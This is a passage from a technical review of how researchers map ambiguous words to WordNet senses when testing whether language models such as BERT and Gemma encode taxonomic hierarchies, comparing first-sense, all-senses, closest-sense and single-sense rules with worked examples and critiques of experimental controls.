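Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, tested for WordNet's hierarchy in BERT-large, a 24-layer encoder model. They used a probe, a small model trained to extract specific information from another model's activations. Their probe learns a linear transformation of the activations so that the squared distance between two words' transformed activations approximates their distance in WordNet's tree. A second version uses the squared length of a transformed activation to approximate the word's depth, or how far it lies below the root.

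The experiments compared a standard probe with a new one that only rotates the activation space and then scales each dimension. The distance task used pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs from the same sentence. As a control, the probes were also trained on randomly generated trees. The figures are Spearman correlations from the best layer. The WordNet figures come from new sentences, while the random-tree figures come from the training sentences, where memorization would show.

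| Target | Standard probe | Rotation-based probe |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet distance | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| WordNet depth | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Distance in random trees | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Depth in random trees | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The low scores for random trees suggest that the probes can't memorize arbitrary structures. Limisiewicz and Mareček think the scores for random distances are above zero because the probes learn basic properties of trees. For example, if two words are each one link from a third, they must be two links from each other.

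To avoid ambiguity, they looked up each word's synset by its lemma and correct part of speech. This separates the noun "plow" from the verb, but it leaves ten candidates for the noun "bank". The lookup needs another rule to choose among them, and if the code takes the first result, that rule is the first-sense rule. Ambiguity is a bigger issue for verbs, which average 2.16 senses in WordNet 3.0, compared with 1.23 for nouns.

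Looking up synsets by lemma also affects probe training, because "bank" gets the same synset in every sentence. Activations still carry information about which word they belong to, so the probe can learn to place "bank" near "slope" even if most of the sentences are about money. If "bank" also appears in the test sentences, the wrong synset doesn't lower the probe's score. The shrinkage formula therefore applies best to tests that compare vectors directly, or to probes tested on words they haven't seen in training.

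Random trees don't fully rule out this kind of learning. A stricter control would give each lemma a random position in WordNet and keep it the same in every sentence, so that a probe could score well on repeated words by memorizing their positions. If the probe also scored highly on that control, the 0.82 would be weak evidence that BERT itself encodes the taxonomy.

The best-performing layers are at least consistent with this concern. The WordNet probes did best around layers 6 to 8 of 24, while the smaller BERT model in Teglia and colleagues' study separated word senses best in layer 10 of 12. The WordNet probes may have done best in those layers because word identity is easy to read there, or because general information about categories is strongest there.

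### Taking the first sense that is deep enough

*Better Language Model with Hypernym Class Prediction* (Bai, Sordoni and colleagues, 2022) used a variant of the first-sense rule to train language models. Early in training, many nouns were replaced with a more general WordNet concept, such as "metallic element" for both "iron" and "magnesium". The model learned to predict the concept first and the exact word later.

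The program goes through a word's noun senses in WordNet's order and takes the first one deep enough in the hierarchy to have a hypernym at the chosen level, counting "entity" as level 1. It also skips words above a frequency limit, which probably removes many of the most ambiguous ones.

A minimum depth can change a word's sense for reasons unrelated to how people use the word. For "bank", the sloping land is on level 6 and the financial institution is on level 8. With a minimum of 7, which Bai and colleagues also tried, the rule would skip the land and choose the institution. But for "plant", it would still choose the factory, on level 8, rather than the organism, on level 7. (Both examples ignore the frequency limit.) In a taxonomic test, a minimum depth would also favor deep synsets, which often tend to be farther from each other.

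The method modestly improved the models' predictions. In the smallest model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 36.5 to 35.9 on the test text. A minimum depth of 6 worked best on the validation text. The improvement shows that the classes helped training. But many of them could help even if the mapping gave some words the wrong sense, so the improvement isn't evidence that the variant picks the sense that dominates a word's vector.

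### Giving each synset a word of its own

A more recent study reversed the direction of the mapping. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, started from WordNet's noun synsets and looked for a word or phrase to represent each one:

1. If a synset contains lemmas that no other synset has, keep those and drop the ones it shares.
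2. Repeat this, since a dropped lemma may now belong to only one synset.
3. Where lemmas are still ambiguous, remove synsets that have nothing below them in the hierarchy. This removed 9,593 synsets.
4. Keep the synsets that now have a lemma of their own, and choose the most frequent such lemma for each.

The third step reflects the view that a word without context should stand for a general sense rather than a narrow one. Limiting the list to words that occur in LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, left 35,352 synset-lemma pairs.

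"Plant" shows how this differs from the first-sense rule. The factory synset also contains "industrial plant", and the organism synset "plant life". As described, the first step would keep these phrases and drop "plant" from both synsets. The word would then remain only in the synsets for an actor hidden in an audience and for something planted secretly. The procedure therefore doesn't assign "plant" to the factory, but it can't use the word for the organism either.

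The second step carries a related risk of giving a word a rare sense, because when all its other senses have unique synonyms, the word gets the one that remains. So a lemma that is unique on the final list can still be ambiguous in the text that shaped its vector.

Orhan and colleagues trained probes similar to Limisiewicz and Mareček's and tested them on held-out synsets. Scores rose with model size, from 0.12 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.29 for the largest they used, and reached 0.42 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version did no better. (The paper calls these scores Spearman correlations in its methods and Pearson correlations in its appendix.)

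Phrases add another complication because the names of related synsets often share a word, such as "dog" and "hunting dog". Speech models trained only on music or environmental sounds still scored between 0.04 and 0.08, and the researchers attribute most of the speech models' scores to similarities in sound. Shared words could also raise text models' scores, but the untrained model used for comparison was a speech model, so it doesn't show by how much.

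The gap between 0.42 here and 0.82 in the BERT study can't be attributed to the sense mapping. Limisiewicz and Mareček compared words within sentences, and common words could appear in both training and testing. Orhan and colleagues used words and phrases without context, compared them across most of the noun hierarchy, and tested on synsets the probe had not seen. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

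## What happens when a word counts under all its senses, or under the closest one?

Unlike the first-sense rule, two other common rules consider all of a word's senses. The all-senses rule counts a word under every synset that contains it, so "bank" counts as sloping land, an institution, a container and so on. For each pair of words, the closest-sense rule uses the two senses that are nearest to each other in WordNet. Both rules are easy to automate because nobody has to decide what "bank" means, but each can raise or lower the taxonomic correlation.

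### One word list for every synset

The all-senses rule underlies a well-known test of WordNet's hierarchy in language models. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They compared synsets rather than words, and estimated a vector for each synset from the words below it:

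1. For each synset, they collected every word that belongs to any synset below it. "Dog" is therefore on the list for "mammal" and on the list for "animal".
2. They added plurals, verb tenses, and capitalized and lowercase forms.
3. They kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets.

An ambiguous word is included in these lists under each of its senses. "Plant" is on the list for "organism" because it can mean a living thing and on the list for "artifact" because it can mean a factory, so its single vector helps determine the vectors of both synsets.

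To estimate a synset's vector, Park and colleagues first subtracted the vocabulary's average vector and rescaled the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They then computed

direction of the synset's vector ∝ *C*⁻¹ · *m*

where *m* is the average of the vectors on the synset's list and *C* is their covariance matrix, which describes how they differ from each other. Multiplying by the inverse of *C* reduces the weight of directions in which the listed words disagree. The method is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard technique for separating groups. The vector's length is the average projection of the listed words onto this direction. Fifty words are far too few to determine a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so the researchers stabilized it with a standard statistical correction.

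### Do the vectors follow the hierarchy?

In the study's theory, adding the vector for "animal" makes animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to each other. Park and colleagues prove that all animal words must then have the same projection onto this vector, and all other words a projection of zero. To test this, they estimated each vector from 70 percent of the words on its list and measured the projections of the remaining 30 percent. On a scale where 1 is the predicted value, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0.

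The test may have been somewhat easier than it looks, because the lists contain several forms of each word. Unless the split kept these forms together, "dog" could have been in the training set while "dogs" was held out.

The theory also doesn't allow ambiguous words to belong to a category by degrees, so "bass" would have to count as a fish as fully as "trout" does. If the vector for "bass" is closer to a weighted sum of its sense vectors, its projection should fall between 0 and 1, and words like it would account for part of the spread around the averages. Park and colleagues don't report the projections of ambiguous words separately.

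The comparison closest to a taxonomic correlation showed visibly higher cosines between the vectors of synsets that are close together in WordNet. The study presents this as two heatmaps without a correlation coefficient, so the result can't be compared numerically with other studies. With shuffled vectors, parents and children still looked alike because a child's list is part of its parent's. But siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" had cosines near zero, so shared list entries can't account for most of the similarity between siblings in the real model.

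A further prediction is that the difference between a child's vector and its parent's is orthogonal to the parent's vector. For example, moving toward "animal" should not favor mammals over birds. The measured cosines were close to 0, but with the full word lists they were also close to 0 for shuffled vectors. Park and colleagues therefore drew an independent 70 percent sample of words for each synset. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to roughly −0.2. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

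Adding the direction from "plant" (the organism) to "animal" raised the model's output scores for animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so many individual pairs changed noticeably.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, reports the same orthogonality for lists of random words such as "toaster" and "penguin". It points out that unrelated vectors are almost always close to orthogonal in a space with this many dimensions. This doesn't fully explain the parent-child result. If a child's vector and a random "parent" vector are orthogonal and equal in length, subtracting the parent from the child gives a vector whose cosine with the parent is −0.71, not 0. Park and colleagues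 ran this control and found values far from 0. Nested word lists better explain a value near 0 among random words.

### How shared words make two synsets look alike

The effect of shared words is easiest to calculate for plain averages of random vectors. Suppose one synset's list has *a* words, another's has *b*, and the lists share *c* words. Every word has a random vector with a squared length of about *d*, and the vectors of different words are nearly orthogonal. Let *u* and *v* be the average vectors of the two lists.

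The dot product of *u* and *v* combines every word on the first list with every word on the second and divides the total by *ab*. Only the *c* shared words meet themselves, and each of these contributes about *d*. All other combinations contribute about zero:

*u* · *v* ≈ *cd*/(*ab*)

By the same reasoning, the squared lengths of *u* and *v* are about *d*/*a* and *d*/*b*. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the cosine:

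cos(*u*, *v*) ≈ *c*/√(*ab*)

For lists of 100 and 64 words with 12 in common, this is 12/80 = 0.15, even though the vectors contain no information about meaning.

Independent 70 percent samples reduce this effect but don't remove it. A shared word has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance of being in both samples, and √(*ab*) is multiplied by 0.7, so the cosine is 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7 times as large.

| Lists of 100 and 64 words | Shared words | Cosine, full lists | Cosine, independent 70% samples |
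|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 64 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Partly overlapping | 12 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Separate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same arithmetic explains the shuffled orthogonality results. If *u* is the parent's average and all the child's words are on the parent's list, then *c* = *b* and *u* · *v* is *d*/*a*, the squared length of *u*. So (*v* − *u*) · *u* is zero for any vectors of this kind, as Park and colleagues show in an appendix. Sampling leaves *u* · *v* unchanged on average but makes *u* longer, because averaging fewer random vectors gives a longer vector. For a child with half as many words as its parent, the expected cosine is −0.24, close to what the study found.

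Park and colleagues use a covariance correction instead of plain averages, so the formula only approximates their vectors. It should work fairly well for shuffled vectors, where no direction stands out and the correction changes little. They use the plain average in their own derivation because the two estimates are similar. For real vectors, the correction could strengthen or weaken the effect of a shared word.

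### Sharing can raise or lower the match

Shared words can help or hurt the match with WordNet, depending on where the two synsets are in the tree. "Bank" falls under both "slope" and "ridge", which are both landforms. If neighboring synsets share more words than distant ones, even random vectors will have cosines that fall with tree distance and a taxonomic correlation above zero. Some of this sharing has nothing to do with ambiguity. "Dog" is on the lists for "canine" and "domestic animal" because one of its synsets has both as parents.

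Regular polysemy has the opposite effect. It makes distant synsets look similar because they share words, and this can hide a real match. For example, "school" names both an organization and a building, and some words name both an animal and its meat.

In real vectors, ambiguity also has a second effect, which makes categories that share words look more alike. Suppose two categories have orthogonal vectors of equal length. Ignoring anything specific to individual words, each unshared word has its category's vector, and each of the 12 shared words has an even mixture of the two. With lists of 100 and 64 words, the two averages then have a cosine of 0.17, even though the category vectors are orthogonal. Independent samples don't remove this effect, because they contain about the same proportion of mixed words. Shuffling does remove it, but also removes everything else the vectors carry about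 meaning, so the study's controls can't show how large the effect was.

The heatmaps use the full lists, so both effects could be present. The shuffled heatmap suggests that the first was small for most siblings, although a cosine of 0.15 would be only a pale shade on a color scale from −1 to 1. Correlating the shuffled cosines with tree distance would measure this effect more precisely. Even a match well above that shuffled baseline could reflect which words occur together in text rather than a taxonomy.

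The overlap formula is also an existing measure of word similarity. For each word, it pools the hypernyms of all its senses, then divides the number of hypernyms two words share by the square root of the product of the two totals. Georgiev and Georgiev tested this and five similar pooling measures on their small set of 65 noun pairs. The six had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings, compared with 0.82 for measures that use the shortest path between the closest pair of senses. According to Georgiev and Georgiev, the two kinds of measure agree for words with one sense, so the difference comes from ambiguous words.

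### The closest-sense rule

Resnik (2011), in *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, an article that first appeared in 1999, defines the rule in terms of similarity:

sim(*w*₁, *w*₂) = max sim(*c*₁, *c*₂), over all senses *c*₁ of *w*₁ and *c*₂ of *w*₂

For tree distances, the maximum becomes a minimum. Resnik traces that version to work by Rada and colleagues from 1989.

Resnik's own measure of similarity scores two senses by the best hypernym they share instead of counting links. The score is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a noun in a text falls under that hypernym, so specific hypernyms, which are rarer, score higher. For "doctor" and "nurse", the physician and the hospital nurse share "health professional", which scores 8.8. If the doctor has a PhD or the nurse is a nanny, the best shared hypernym is "person", which scores 2.0. The closest-sense rule therefore picks the physician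 and the hospital nurse, as most readers would.

People who rate word pairs also seem to go by the closest senses. According to *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016), "bank" and "money" are rated 8.5 out of 10 in a widely used dataset, which is reasonable only if the raters were thinking of the financial institution. The paper objects that a vector can score worse against such ratings because it captures a different sense.

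The rule can also connect words through senses that nobody had in mind. Resnik's measure gives "tobacco" and "alcohol" a similarity of 7.6, because both are drugs, but "tobacco" and "horse" get 8.3, because "horse" is also slang for heroin. Counting links leads to the same mistake in the phrase "telecommunications products and services units", where it connects "product" in the sense of a multiplied quantity with "unit" in the sense of a single undivided whole. Resnik thought cases like "horse" were probably rare. They may matter more in a taxonomic test, which compares every word with every other, including thousands of pairs that no one would normally consider together.

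### Words with many senses come out near everything

The more senses a word has, the more chances it has to be close to another word. Suppose, for illustration, that two random senses have a 10 percent chance of being within six links of each other. The chance that at least one combination is that close then rises quickly:

| Senses of the first word | Senses of the second word | Chance of a combination within six links |
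|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 5 | 93% |

The calculation treats the combinations as independent, which exaggerates the increase because some senses of a word are neighbors. The direction is still certain, because adding a sense can never make a closest-sense distance longer.

Frequent words tend to have more senses, so the closest-sense rule gives them shorter distances on average. This raises the taxonomic correlation if a model's vectors for frequent words are also closer together, and lowers it if they are farther apart, for reasons unrelated to taxonomy.

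A measurement by Regneri and colleagues suggests that the second case can occur. Ambiguous words had slightly more distant neighbors than words with one sense, whereas the closest-sense rule would give them nearer ones. In word2vec vectors trained on recipes, the average cosine distance between a word and its 20 nearest neighbors was 0.21 for words with one sense, 0.24 for words with related senses and 0.28 for homonyms. In vectors trained on simple stories, the figures were 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32. The result covers only nearest neighbors in two small collections of text, and it doesn't separate ambiguity from frequency. The direction could differ in a large language model.

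A few very ambiguous words can affect many pairs. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), a comparison of concepts in people and language models, counted the WordNet senses of its test words. Most had only one or two, but "running" had 52, and "saw" and "block" had 28 each, counts that appear to include verb senses. The paper concludes that ambiguity is unlikely to explain its results because most of the words are unambiguous. That argument would be weaker for a test based on pairs. If one word in ten has dozens of senses, 19 percent of the pairs contain at least one such word.

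### "Bank" is near two words that are far apart

Under the closest-sense rule, an ambiguous word can be near two words that are far from each other. "Bank" is 1 link from both "slope" and "credit union", but those two are 12 links apart. This violates the triangle inequality, which ordinary distances obey. Going from one place to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly, so two words that are each 1 link from "bank" should be at most 2 links apart.

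The closest-sense rule breaks the triangle inequality because it uses different senses of "bank" in different pairs, whereas a static vector keeps the word in one position. Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015) argue in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* that giving an ambiguous word a single vector also distorts the positions of other words. In their example, "plant" has to be near both "pollen" and "refinery", so its vector pulls those two words together. The inequality only limits how far apart "pollen" and "refinery" can be, and the paper doesn't measure whether they move closer.

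Cosine distance is more flexible than tree distance here because it doesn't always obey the triangle inequality, although the angle between vectors does. A vector halfway between two orthogonal vectors is at a cosine distance of 0.29 from each, while they are at a distance of 1 from each other. So "bank" can be moderately close to two unrelated words, but not very close to both, because two words that are each at a cosine distance of 0.05 from "bank" can be at most 0.20 from each other.

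A model could therefore represent every sense accurately and still fail to reproduce closest-sense distances. Rank correlation is easier to match because it requires only the right order, and any order is possible for three words. But with many ambiguous words on a list, even the order may be impossible to reproduce. People's judgments don't have this limit. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that two words can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. Closest-sense distances can thus model human ratings well and still be a poor target for vectors.

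### Choosing the sense that fits the expected answer

In some studies, researchers already know which category a word should belong to, and can use it to choose the sense. Hanna and Mareček (2021) did this in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, which Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*. Hanna and Mareček asked BERT to fill in the missing word in prompts such as "An apple is a ...". Their 863 test words came from lists that people had written for categories such as fruit. For each word, they took the first WordNet sense with the expected category among its hypernyms, then put a SemCor sentence that used this sense before the prompt.

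Adding a SemCor sentence lowered the share of words for which BERT's first answer was the expected category from 38.7 to 33.6 percent, not counting answers that repeated the test word. Hanna and Mareček looked at the answers and found that BERT often continued the SemCor text sensibly without naming a category, so the drop is weak evidence about whether they had chosen the right senses. Handwritten sentences raised the share to 44.8 percent, although some may have hinted at the answer.

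Using the expected category is reasonable here because it comes from people, not the model. A person who lists "orange" as a fruit has already chosen the sense. But the word's vector may still mostly reflect another sense, and a static vector for "orange" would have to represent the color too.

The method becomes circular if the model's output is used to choose the expected answer. An experimenter who picks whichever sense is closest to the model's answer, or best fits its vectors, gives every ambiguous word several chances to succeed. If each sense has a 10 percent chance of fitting by luck, a word with five senses has a 41 percent chance, as in the table above. A fair control would apply the same selection to shuffled vectors.

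Accepting answers that fit *any* sense also makes it easier to score well. When Hanna and Mareček accepted any WordNet hypernym as well as the expected category, the score without added sentences rose from 38.7 to 46.6 percent. Part of this increase is legitimate, since an oak is both a tree and a plant. Cao and colleagues went further by accepting related words from every sense of a test word, which increased the average number of correct hypernyms from 1.2 to 8.9. They then removed any word that stood in two different relations to the test word. For example, "conclusion" is a synonym of "ending" in one pair of senses and a more specific term in another.

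Cao and colleagues have a good reason for accepting several answers. If "color" and "fruit" are separate test items for "orange" and only the model's first answer counts, even a model that has learned both can't score above 50 percent. They also point out that accepting more answers will generally make their scores higher than earlier ones.

### Is it fair to compare a mixed vector with every sense?

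Keeping all the senses is defensible when the vectors are static, because if the vector for "bank" is a mixture, assigning it to a single synset also misrepresents it. This argument fits Park and colleagues' experiment especially well, since it uses unembedding vectors. The unembedding vector for "bank" has to give the word a high score after a text about rivers and after a text about loans, so it is reasonable to list the word under both senses.

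The degree to which a vector mixes a word's senses varies between words and between sets of vectors. *Learning Sense-Specific Static Embeddings using Contextualised Word Embeddings as a Proxy* (2021) reports that the nearest neighbors of "bank" in GloVe are a mixture of financial and riverside words. *Using Multi-Sense Vector Embeddings for Reverse Dictionaries* (2019) instead places the word's single vector among "banker", "lender" and "money", away from words like "riverside". In the vectors that Neelakantan and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the neighbors of "apple" include both "pear" and "macintosh", but the five nearest neighbors of "fox" are all television networks or stations. The five nearest neighbors of "rock" all concern music, so listing the word under stones and music with equal weight would misdescribe its vector.

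The obvious remedy is to weight the senses. Resnik proposed a measure that includes all the hypernyms two words share and weights them according to context. For tree distances, one could average the distances over a word's senses, weighting each sense by its frequency. The table shows the results of several rules for "bank", using only its two main senses and assuming that 80 percent of its uses refer to the institution.

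| Rule | bank – slope | bank – credit union | slope – credit union |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sense | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Closest sense | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Average, equal weights | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Average, weighted by frequency | 9 | 3.4 | 12 |

Averaging solves the triangle problem. The inequality holds for each sense of "bank" separately, so it also holds for the average. In the last row, for example, 9 + 3.4 is more than 12. The weighted average also places "bank" closer to "credit union" than to "slope", which matches its main use.

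Averages move very ambiguous words toward the middle, so a word with ten scattered senses ends up at a moderate distance from almost everything. Frequency can therefore still affect the correlation, though in a different way. The weights are also hard to get right. WordNet's counts come from a small set of old texts. Cosine distance also gives a frequent sense more influence than its share of uses, so even accurate frequencies could give rare senses too much weight.

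The case for keeping every sense is much weaker for contextual activations. In "we sat on the bank of the river", "bank" has one meaning, and a model that has processed the whole sentence can use the context to identify it. Also counting this occurrence under the financial institution sense would add an avoidable error.

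## Does leaving out ambiguous words solve the problem?

The most direct way to deal with ambiguous words is to leave them out. The unambiguous-words rule keeps only words that have one sense or one clearly dominant sense. If a word has only one sense, the first-sense, all-senses and closest-sense rules all assign it to the same synset, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Whether the unambiguous-words rule works depends on how unambiguous the remaining words are, and on what else changes when the others are removed.

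### Choosing one word for each synset

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) asked whether a hierarchy could form in word vectors simply because related words occur near each other in text. Their test required each word to have one position in WordNet.

They started with 17,566 noun lemmas that are single tokens in Gemma 2B, the model that Park and colleagues studied. For each lemma and each synset that contains it, they calculated

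score(lemma, synset) = count of the lemma in this synset / count of the lemma in all its synsets

The counts come from WordNet's hand-tagged texts and include other parts of speech. A noun with 100 tagged uses, 80 of them in one synset, scores 0.8 for that synset. The highest-scoring lemma represents the synset, and frequency in English breaks ties. Nava and Wyart removed synsets with no clear top-scoring lemma, which left 11,735 pairs of one synset and one lemma.

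Removing synsets left gaps in the hierarchy. To close them, Nava and Wyart gave every synset a single parent, choosing the one that puts it deepest, so "dog" goes under "canine" rather than "domestic animal". They then attached each remaining synset to its nearest remaining ancestor, a step called contraction. The test uses distances in the contracted tree.

### Unique but not always unambiguous

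This filter ensures that each word has one position on the list, but the word can still have several senses in English because there is no minimum score. A lemma with only a fifth of its uses in a synset can still represent that synset if the other candidates score lower.

Nava and Wyart's own example shows this. Their tree splits "organism" into "plant" and "animal", and then into "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". Of these seven words, only "animal" has a single noun sense in WordNet 3.0. "Fish" is also a food, and "plant" is also a factory. WordNet lists the factory sense first, so if the order reflects the counts, "plant" scores at most 0.5 as an organism. The tree is an illustration, and Nava and Wyart fixed its top level in advance, but they describe it as one of the valid trees.

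A word that never occurs in the tagged texts scores zero, even if it has only one sense, so it ranks below an ambiguous word that has 2 of its 40 tagged uses in the same synset. With so little tagged text, this could happen fairly often, and the filter would replace an unambiguous word with an ambiguous one.

The filter excludes phrases, so "bank" is the only eligible word for both the sloping land and the financial institution. The description doesn't specify which of the two synsets would keep the word.

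A strict single-sense rule would avoid these problems, but it would make the test much harder to run. The test needs complete trees in which general concepts such as "bird" and "plant" are words on the list, and general words often have several senses.

### Comparing vectors with a whole tree

Nava and Wyart computed word2vec-style vectors directly from how often words occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia. They found that words closer together in the hierarchy do occur together more often. In the contracted tree, the fitted curve for this tendency falls by about 71 percent with each additional link between the words. The decline also holds among pairs whose closest shared ancestor is at the same depth, so how specific that ancestor is doesn't fully explain it.

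If co-occurrence depends only on tree distance in this way, the main patterns in the vectors follow mathematically. The strongest pattern has the same sign for every word. The next separates the largest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate smaller branches, such as birds and fish.

To check this, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words, with a root, two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. For each tree they made two 15-by-15 tables. One contains the dot products of the words' actual vectors, and the other contains the values that the fitted curve predicts from tree distance. The eigenvectors of each table are its main patterns, in order of strength. The comparison uses the top *k* patterns from each:

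*g*(*k*) = (1/*k*) · ‖*U*ₖᵀ*V*ₖ‖²

*U*ₖ and *V*ₖ hold the top *k* eigenvectors of the two tables, and the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared entries. If the two sets of patterns span the same space, *g*(*k*) is 1. For unrelated patterns, it averages *k*/15. Comparing whole sets makes sense because patterns can mix freely when the theory gives them equal strength, as it does for the bird–fish and flower–tree splits. Adding up *g*(*k*) − *k*/15 for all *k* from 1 to 15 gives the alignment area, which is about 0 by chance and at most 7.

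The alignment was well above chance for word2vec and for Gemma's unembedding vectors, across the 21 root concepts that had enough words below them. Nava and Wyart present these results as graphs. They compared them with two kinds of shuffling:

- The global shuffle reassigns vectors across the entire word list, so a tree of organisms gets vectors for unrelated words.
- The within-tree shuffle keeps a tree's own 15 vectors but swaps their positions. This is the stricter control, because a set of organism words could have a distinctive structure even in the wrong order.

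The real arrangement did better than both. With smaller trees of seven words, which allowed 144 roots, it still beat the within-tree shuffle for most roots.

The match was much weaker for contextual activations. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B single words such as "Animal" and took activations from the middle layer. The match was still better than both controls, but a single word gives no clue to which sense is meant, and they didn't try other layers or prompts.

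Co-occurrence alone also approximately reproduced Park and colleagues' orthogonality result. So even if each word is mapped to the right sense, a match with WordNet doesn't show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

The shuffles test whether the vectors match the hierarchy, but they leave the word list unchanged, so they can't show how another filter would change the result. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that their analysis leaves out ambiguous words, and suggest studying how language models use context to represent them. But the ambiguous words "plant" and "fish" appear in the example, so it is more accurate to say that the analysis leaves out most *senses* of ambiguous words.

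### Requiring exactly one sense

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) used a stricter filter in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*. In an earlier test, BERT had to complete sentences such as "A robin is a ..." for 18 nouns in nine categories, including birds, vehicles and tools. Ravichander and colleagues extended the test to 576 nouns, keeping only those with a single sense in WordNet. They don't mention applying this filter to the nine category words, which include "fish" and "tree".

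| Percentage of correct answers | 18 original nouns | 576 single-sense nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Category is BERT's first answer | 38.9 | 23.1 |
| Category is among its first five answers | 100 | 49.0 |
| Choosing among the nine categories | 100 | 67.5 |
| Same choice, with plural nouns | 77.8 | 44.1 |

The drop in first answers could partly be chance, since 38.9 percent is only 7 out of 18. If BERT's real success rate were 23.1 percent, it would get at least 7 right about one time in ten. The drop from 100 to 49 percent in the second row is far too large for chance to explain.

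The single-sense rule can't explain the whole drop either, because the type of word also changed. The original nouns came from a psychology experiment and include familiar words such as "robin", "trout" and "car", all of which the rule would exclude. WordNet gives "car" five noun senses, "trout" one sense for the fish and one for its flesh, and "robin" separate senses for a European and an American bird. The larger set includes "bedbug", "penknife" and "imaret", a kind of inn, for which BERT predicted "noun".

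Both senses of "robin" are birds, so the word's ambiguity would not have harmed this test. A rule that counts senses treats "robin" and "bank" alike, although only "bank" has meanings in distant parts of the hierarchy.

Ravichander and colleagues also measured the effect of word frequency. Among nouns that had already passed the single-sense filter, those that BERT classified correctly occurred 5,098 times in Wikipedia on average, compared with 4,360 for the others. Although the difference is fairly modest, it is statistically significant and shows that a filter that changes word frequency can change the result.

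Removing ambiguity does not prevent other problems with a test. Ravichander and colleagues used the same nouns to train a classifier to judge from two words' activations whether one was a hypernym of the other. Its accuracy was 92.8 percent on new nouns paired with hypernyms from training, but only 58.5 percent when the hypernyms were also new, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The first score therefore depended heavily on the classifier having seen the hypernyms before.

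Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, object that most words in use are ambiguous, so the results for the 576 nouns may not apply to them. This is a fair criticism of how far the results generalize, but it doesn't make the results wrong for the words tested. They also criticize Limisiewicz and Mareček for not stating whether their words were ambiguous. With the single-sense rule, readers at least know which words a result covers. Hanna and Mareček instead kept ambiguous words and used sentences to indicate the sense.

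### Requiring a dominant sense

A compromise is to accept ambiguous words if one sense is common enough. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) did this in *AutoLexSteer*, a study of steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to push its output toward a chosen word. They picked 15 target nouns from the 10,000 most frequent words in a large web collection. Each noun's dominant WordNet sense accounts for at least 70 percent of its uses.

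That threshold is sensible for static vectors, since a 70:30 split already leaves a word's vector close to its frequent sense. The larger problem is estimating the share. If a word has two equally common senses and ten independent tagged uses, there is a 34 percent chance that one sense gets at least seven of them and the word passes. A word whose main sense has a true share of 80 percent fails 12 percent of the time.

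One of the 15 targets is "bank", which clearly refers to the financial institution, since its clues include "teller" and "account". But if one sense of "bank" had a 70 percent share in WordNet's counts, it should be the sloping land, which WordNet lists first. Either the frequencies came from somewhere else, or the word passed the threshold because of a sense the researchers didn't intend. This probably matters little for steering, because the clues establish the meaning. But a taxonomic test that used WordNet's dominant sense would classify "bank" as a slope.

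### Keeping only what the model knows

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. Each item has one parent, so Cairo belongs to Egypt and Egypt to Northern Africa. This avoids the problem of multiple parents, but names can still be ambiguous. "Turkey", for instance, is in the hierarchy of places but can also mean a bird. The prompts contain five other examples from the same hierarchy, which helps indicate the intended meaning.

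For each model, Sakata and colleagues kept only the items whose parent the model identified in a multiple-choice question. They learned linear transformations that connect an item's activation with its parent's, and tested these on parts of the hierarchy not used for training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the correct parent in 52 percent of cases for research topics and 93 percent for organizations, with the other three domains in between.

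These scores describe how the model represents relations it already knows, which is what the study set out to examine. They would overstate how much of a hierarchy the model has learned, because they exclude the items the filter removed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the filter kept about 90 percent of the places at the lowest level, but only 44 percent of the research topics (1,959 of 4,464). The model may have guessed some of those topics correctly. Each question has five options, so a model that knew 30 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would also get about 44 percent right.

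The study also shows how much a filter can matter. To compare four models fairly, Sakata and colleagues repeated the evaluation on only the items that all four had answered correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy in each domain changed by at most 0.03. But a second measure, which tests whether editing an activation changes the parent that the model predicts, fell from 0.35 to 0.12 for research topics, even though items that every model knows might be expected to be easier.

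### What else changes with the word list

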